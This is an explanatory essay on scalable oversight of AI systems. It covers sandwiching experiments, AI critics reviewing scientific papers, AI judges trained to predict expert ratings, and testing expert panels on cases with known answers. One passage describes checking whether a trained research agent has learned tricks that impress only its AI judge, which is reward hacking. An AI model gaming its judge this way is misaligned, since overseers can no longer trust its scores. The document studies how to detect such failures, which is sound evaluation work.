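To find out whether weaker judges can oversee a stronger system, researchers need cases where someone else knows the truth. *Sandwiching* provides these cases by placing the system between non-experts and experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) credits the idea to Cotra (2021) and Bowman and colleagues (2022). It describes a setup in which a non-expert supervises a capable model using an oversight method, and an expert who took no part in the supervision then evaluates the result.

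Suppose general practitioners judge an AI system's advice on rare heart conditions, and cardiologists later score their judgements. Unaided, the general practitioners pick the better advice 60% of the time. With a new method of questioning the system, they reach 72%, and cardiologists doing the same task reach 90%. The method has closed 12 points of the 30-point gap between the two groups, or 40%.

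Sandwiching can't directly test oversight of a system that knows more than every expert, because no expert knows enough to check the results. Later facts can partly replace the experts. In the rainfall studies, for example, researchers could use the observed rain to check whether the judgements forecasters made without hindsight were sound. Researchers can also vary the gap in knowledge between the overseers and the system by testing students, general practitioners and junior cardiologists on the same cases. If an oversight method helps less and less as the gap widens, it is unlikely to work for a system that knows far more than anyone.

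Giving raters an AI assistant is an obvious method to test this way. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people rated the accuracy of AI-written sentences. Some of them also saw information from an AI fact-checker in a separate box, so the researchers could compare assisted and unassisted groups. But such help can backfire if people simply accept what they read. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which it proved hard to help judges who could see the output of an AI system they knew was usually right. A sensible precaution is to ask raters for their own verdict before showing them the assistant's, and to record both.

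Sometimes no single expert can judge a case, but several can each rule out a wrong answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes using labels that only identify a wrong answer. Suppose each patient has one of four possible diagnoses, and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones, chosen at random. An AI system that gets the diagnosis wrong will pick the ruled-out one about a third of the time, so if it does this for 5% of patients, its error rate is about 15%. Researchers can use the same labels to score any number of systems, but the estimates are less precise than with a full answer key. With 400 patients, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points instead of 3.5.

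### AI critics

A person who can't find the flaw in a long piece of work may still be able to confirm it once someone points it out, which is what AI critics are meant to do. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, tested three of them on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms, some from the journals' human reviewers and some from AI models that newer ones have since replaced. They judged whether each criticism was correct, then how significant it was, then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

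| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Top marks on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI models' criticisms were less often correct than the best human reviewer's, but the correct ones were more significant. Part of the difference in significance may come from the instructions, which limited the models to five points per paper, while the human reviews contained 8.8 on average. With the same limit, a human reviewer would probably have left out the typos. Kim and colleagues consider the limit a handicap for the AI, but it could easily have raised the average significance of the AI's points.

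The scientists' own ratings were not fully reliable either. When two of them rated the same criticism, they disagreed about its correctness 14% of the time, about as often as they judged GPT-5.2 wrong. Random disagreement would tend to shrink the gap between humans and AI, but a shared prejudice could create one, and the AI reviews were probably easy to recognise because each point had a fixed layout with quotations and comments.

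For oversight, the AI critics' most useful feature is that 26% of their criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and about 82% of these were correct. But an AI review contained 4.2 criticisms on average, so at these error rates a reader would see about two false ones in every three reviews. The false ones often came from ignorance of a subfield's conventions, where a non-specialist is least able to notice the mistake, so an overseer who trusts the critic could reject good work.

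Adding AI critics brings less variety of criticism than adding human ones. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism in about 21% of the pairs that Kim and colleagues compared, while two human reviewers did so in about 3%. If AI critics also miss the same flaws, an overseer might mistake the lack of objections from three of them for three independent assurances that a paper is sound. The study can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows all the flaws in the 82 papers. Planting known errors in some of the papers would have shown how many of those errors the critics missed.

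### AI judges in place of experts

Experts can't compare every output of a system that produces thousands a day, so developers train AI judges to predict what experts would prefer. Bao and colleagues trained one on their scientists' ratings, then tested it on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently. The figures are the percentages of pairs on which each judge agreed with the scientist, and guessing would get 50%.

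| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biologists' ratings | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained on social scientists' ratings | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Best existing reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | 43% | 41% | 55% |

Training on experts' ratings clearly helped. Bao and colleagues point out that human peer reviewers agree with each other on only 61% of pairs, but they calculated that figure from reviews of full conference papers, where both reviewers were judging someone else's work. The trained judges predicted how authors would rate short hypotheses based on the authors' own papers, so the comparison doesn't show that the judges match a human colleague at the same task.

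The 67% also measures agreement with what scientists thought was probably true, and most of the hypotheses remain untested. In the study that rated research ideas before and after execution, the early ratings did little to predict the later ones. An AI judge could copy such ratings perfectly and still be no better at predicting results.

An AI judge can give scores close to the experts' but still be poor at telling which work is better. Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Better Ideas*, compared four AI judges with human reviewers on 70 one-page research proposals by student teams. GPT-4.1's scores differed from the panel's average by 0.48 points on a five-point scale, less than the 0.57 for an individual human reviewer. But its rankings agreed less with the panel's, with a Kendall's tau (a measure of agreement between rankings) of 0.42, compared with 0.57 for individual reviewers.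 Qwen 2.5 72B's scores differed by 0.58 points on average, almost the same as a human reviewer's, but its tau was 0.02, which means its ranking was almost unrelated to the panel's. A judge that gives every proposal about 3.5 will rarely be far from the average score, but its scores don't help a funder choose between proposals.

The comparison slightly favours the humans, because each reviewer's own scores counted towards the panel average. Even so, Qwen's rankings were almost unrelated to the panel's. Researchers choosing an AI judge should therefore test it on the decision it will make, usually a choice between outputs.

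GPT-4.1 also scored proposals written with AI help 0.13 points higher on average than those written without it, while the human panel saw no difference. If AI judges favour AI-assisted work, a developer who relies on them will overestimate how much the assistance helps. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the gap between GPT-4.1's preference and the panel's was not quite significant (p = 0.059). The two groups of teams also worked on the same research question in only one case out of 20, so the higher scores may reflect the topics rather than the AI help.

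*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* offers a rare check on an AI judge after developers have trained a system on its scores. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) built Faraday, an AI agent that tries to reproduce figures from published papers. One AI model writes a marking scheme, or *rubric*, for each figure, and another uses it to score Faraday's attempts. Those scores are the reward in Faraday's training. The researchers then asked PhD holders and PhD students to rank attempts without telling them which system had made each one.

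In the first of two checks, 19 people ranked attempts at the ten figures on which the rubric judge and a simpler AI judge disagreed most. They sided with the rubric judge on 63% of the disputed pairs, which was not significantly better than chance (p = 0.109). Tau was 0.66 between two runs of the rubric judge, 0.30 between two people, and 0.19 between the rubric judge and a person. Without ties, these values correspond to agreement on 83%, 65% and about 60% of pairs. The judge's rankings are therefore much more consistent with each other than with a person's. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary figures, since these were chosen to be contentious.

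For the second check, Falck and colleagues picked cases in which the rubric judge had scored Faraday well above both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The human expert also put Faraday first in 29 of 41 rankings (71%), compared with the 33% expected by chance. Because of how the cases were chosen, this can't show that experts prefer Faraday in general, as the researchers say. But it is a good way to check whether Faraday has learned tricks that impress only the judge. If it has, they should be most common where the judge scored Faraday furthest ahead. The experts agreed with the judge in most of these rankings, and the 12 in which they didn't would be the place to start looking for tricks.

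### Testing a panel with known answers

To measure how far expert preferences can be trusted for oversight, researchers can mix resolved cases, whose answers they already know, into the panel's ordinary work and count how often the panel prefers the correct answer. The experts should know that such cases exist but not which ones they are.

The known answers need checking first. Two specialists should solve each case separately, and a third should settle any difference. If the panel and the answer key disagree, someone should recheck both, as Chandra and colleagues did. Someone should also recheck a random sample of cases on which the panel and the key agree, because reviewing only the disagreements will miss errors that both share.

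The choice of wrong answers matters just as much. The doctors in the drug example were right 87.5% of the time on random pairs, but always chose wrongly when the wrong answer was convincing. Researchers should therefore have the system write many answers to each question, ask a separate group of experts to rate them, and use the highest-rated wrong answer in the test. If an AI judge helps select the system's outputs, the test should also include the wrong answers that the judge rates highest.

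They can then measure accuracy at each level of difficulty. They should define difficulty without using the panel's results, for example as the time a specialist needs to solve the problem unaided. In the invented results below, each percentage comes from 100 independent judgements.

| Time a specialist needs | Correct against a random wrong answer | Correct against the highest-rated wrong answer |
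|---|---|---|
| Less than an hour | 92% | 84% |
| About a day | 80% | 61% |
| More than a week | 66% | 48% |

The right-hand column is the better guide for a system trained or selected for approval. On problems that take less than an hour, the 95% confidence interval is about 76% to 90%, so the panel's preference is useful evidence. On day-long problems, the interval is 51% to 70%, which is barely better than guessing, and the team should test more cases or give the experts better tools before relying on the result. On the longest problems, the interval of 38% to 58% includes chance, so the panel's approval should not count as a reason to accept an answer.

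As with a non-inferiority margin, the team should set the minimum accuracy beforehand, based on how serious a mistake would be. Accuracy slightly above chance might be enough for choosing which of two drug candidates to test first, but not for giving one to patients. If accuracy is well below 50%, the experts should not simply reverse their votes, because the next version of the system may make different errors. For the same reason, the team needs to repeat the test whenever the system changes.

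The test requires problems with known answers, so it excludes the hardest ones, where oversight matters most. The results above therefore can't be extended to problems that would take a specialist a year. But accuracy has already fallen from 84% to 48%, and there is no good reason to expect it to recover on harder problems. For those, the team could accept an answer only after a program has checked the proof, an independent group has repeated the calculation, or an experiment has confirmed the prediction.
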